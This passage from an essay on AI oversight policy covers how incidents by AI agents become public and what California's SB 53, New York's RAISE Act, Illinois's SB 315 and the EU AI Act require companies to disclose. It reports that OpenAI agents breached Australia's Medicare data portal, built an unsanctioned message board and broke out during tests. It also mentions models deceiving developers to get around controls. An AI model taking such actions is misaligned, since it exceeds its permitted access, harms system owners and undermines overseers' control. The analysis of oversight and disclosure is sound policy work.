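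These cases could help other companies recognize the same problem, as United's warning could have helped TWA. They can't show a trend, because OpenAI chose what to publish and readers don't know how many similar events it left out or how much work its agents did. The cases may cluster in May and June because the agents behaved worse then, or because investigators searched those months most carefully after the Hugging Face breach. A neutral body could begin to distinguish between these explanations if every company sent it incident reports and a count of its agents' working hours.

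Incidents can also become public long after they happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the Australian government did not find out until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

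A delay of that length could include both the time a company takes to discover what its agent did and the time it then takes to tell the victim. Slow discovery points to weak monitoring, while slow notification suggests that staff did not think the event was serious or that nobody was responsible for deciding whether to notify the victim. A report that gave the dates of the event, its discovery and the notification would show how long each step took. During the delay, the owner of the portal could not look for further damage, and other people running such systems had no reason to check their own.

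### What the laws reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first of three state laws aimed at the largest AI developers. It makes changes to written policy easier to see. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved.

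A reader can therefore compare each stated reason with what happened next. But the law punishes a company for breaking its framework, not for writing a vague one. A company that promises 20 days of outside testing may face a penalty if it gives only 15. If it promises "appropriate" testing instead, it can cut the days without revising its framework, so lawyers may well advise clients to leave the numbers out.

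SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has already caused harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior and applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The message board that OpenAI's agents built in May 2026 might not have met any of these definitions. Normalization begins with departures from procedure that end well, and most of these would go unreported.

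The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without companies' names. There are so few large developers that the office may have to keep the summary very general to avoid identifying them.

The law's whistleblower rules could reveal more problems. They protect staff responsible for managing these risks who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But like the companies' existing channels, these rules are better suited to clear breaches than to a gradual decline in standards.

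New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline could produce better evidence about drift because staff would have less time to settle on a tidier account. In both states, however, somebody at the company must first decide that an event counts as an incident, so staff will not report events they regard as "in family."

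Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), this is the first such requirement in any state. Annual audits would provide continuity, and a company could not cancel them after a bad result. How much drift they find will depend on what auditors compare the company's practice with. If auditors use only the current framework, a company could loosen its framework and still pass. Auditors who also used the 2026 version could report how far the company had moved from it.

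European regulators can demand more than any of the three states, but much of what they receive stays confidential. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their developers. Companies that signed the act's code of practice send the Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but need to publish only summaries, if anything. Officials who keep these reports could compare each model's tests with those of the previous model. Their authority over the research stage is less certain. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption covers the tests in which agents broke out. If they are right, the act would not apply to the period when OpenAI's staff missed their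 warnings.

### What stays private

None of these laws requires a company to publish how many days it spent testing a model, what waivers it granted, what share of its agents' work it monitors or what objections its staff raised.

Over four releases, outside testing at the imaginary company fell to eight days, against a requirement of 20. If the requirement was only an internal rule, the company had no change to a published framework to explain. Nobody was hurt, so it had no incident to report. It could have published a summary on time with each model, truthfully stating that outside experts had tested it. An embedded assessor might have noticed the decline, and an Illinois auditor might notice it from 2028, but the public would not have learned of it from the documents the company had to publish.

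Companies could fill much of this gap by publishing a testing log and the number of open waivers with each system card. They might then reclassify waivers as something else, or stretch a test over more days without doing more work. An auditor with access to the register and the test logs could check for both.
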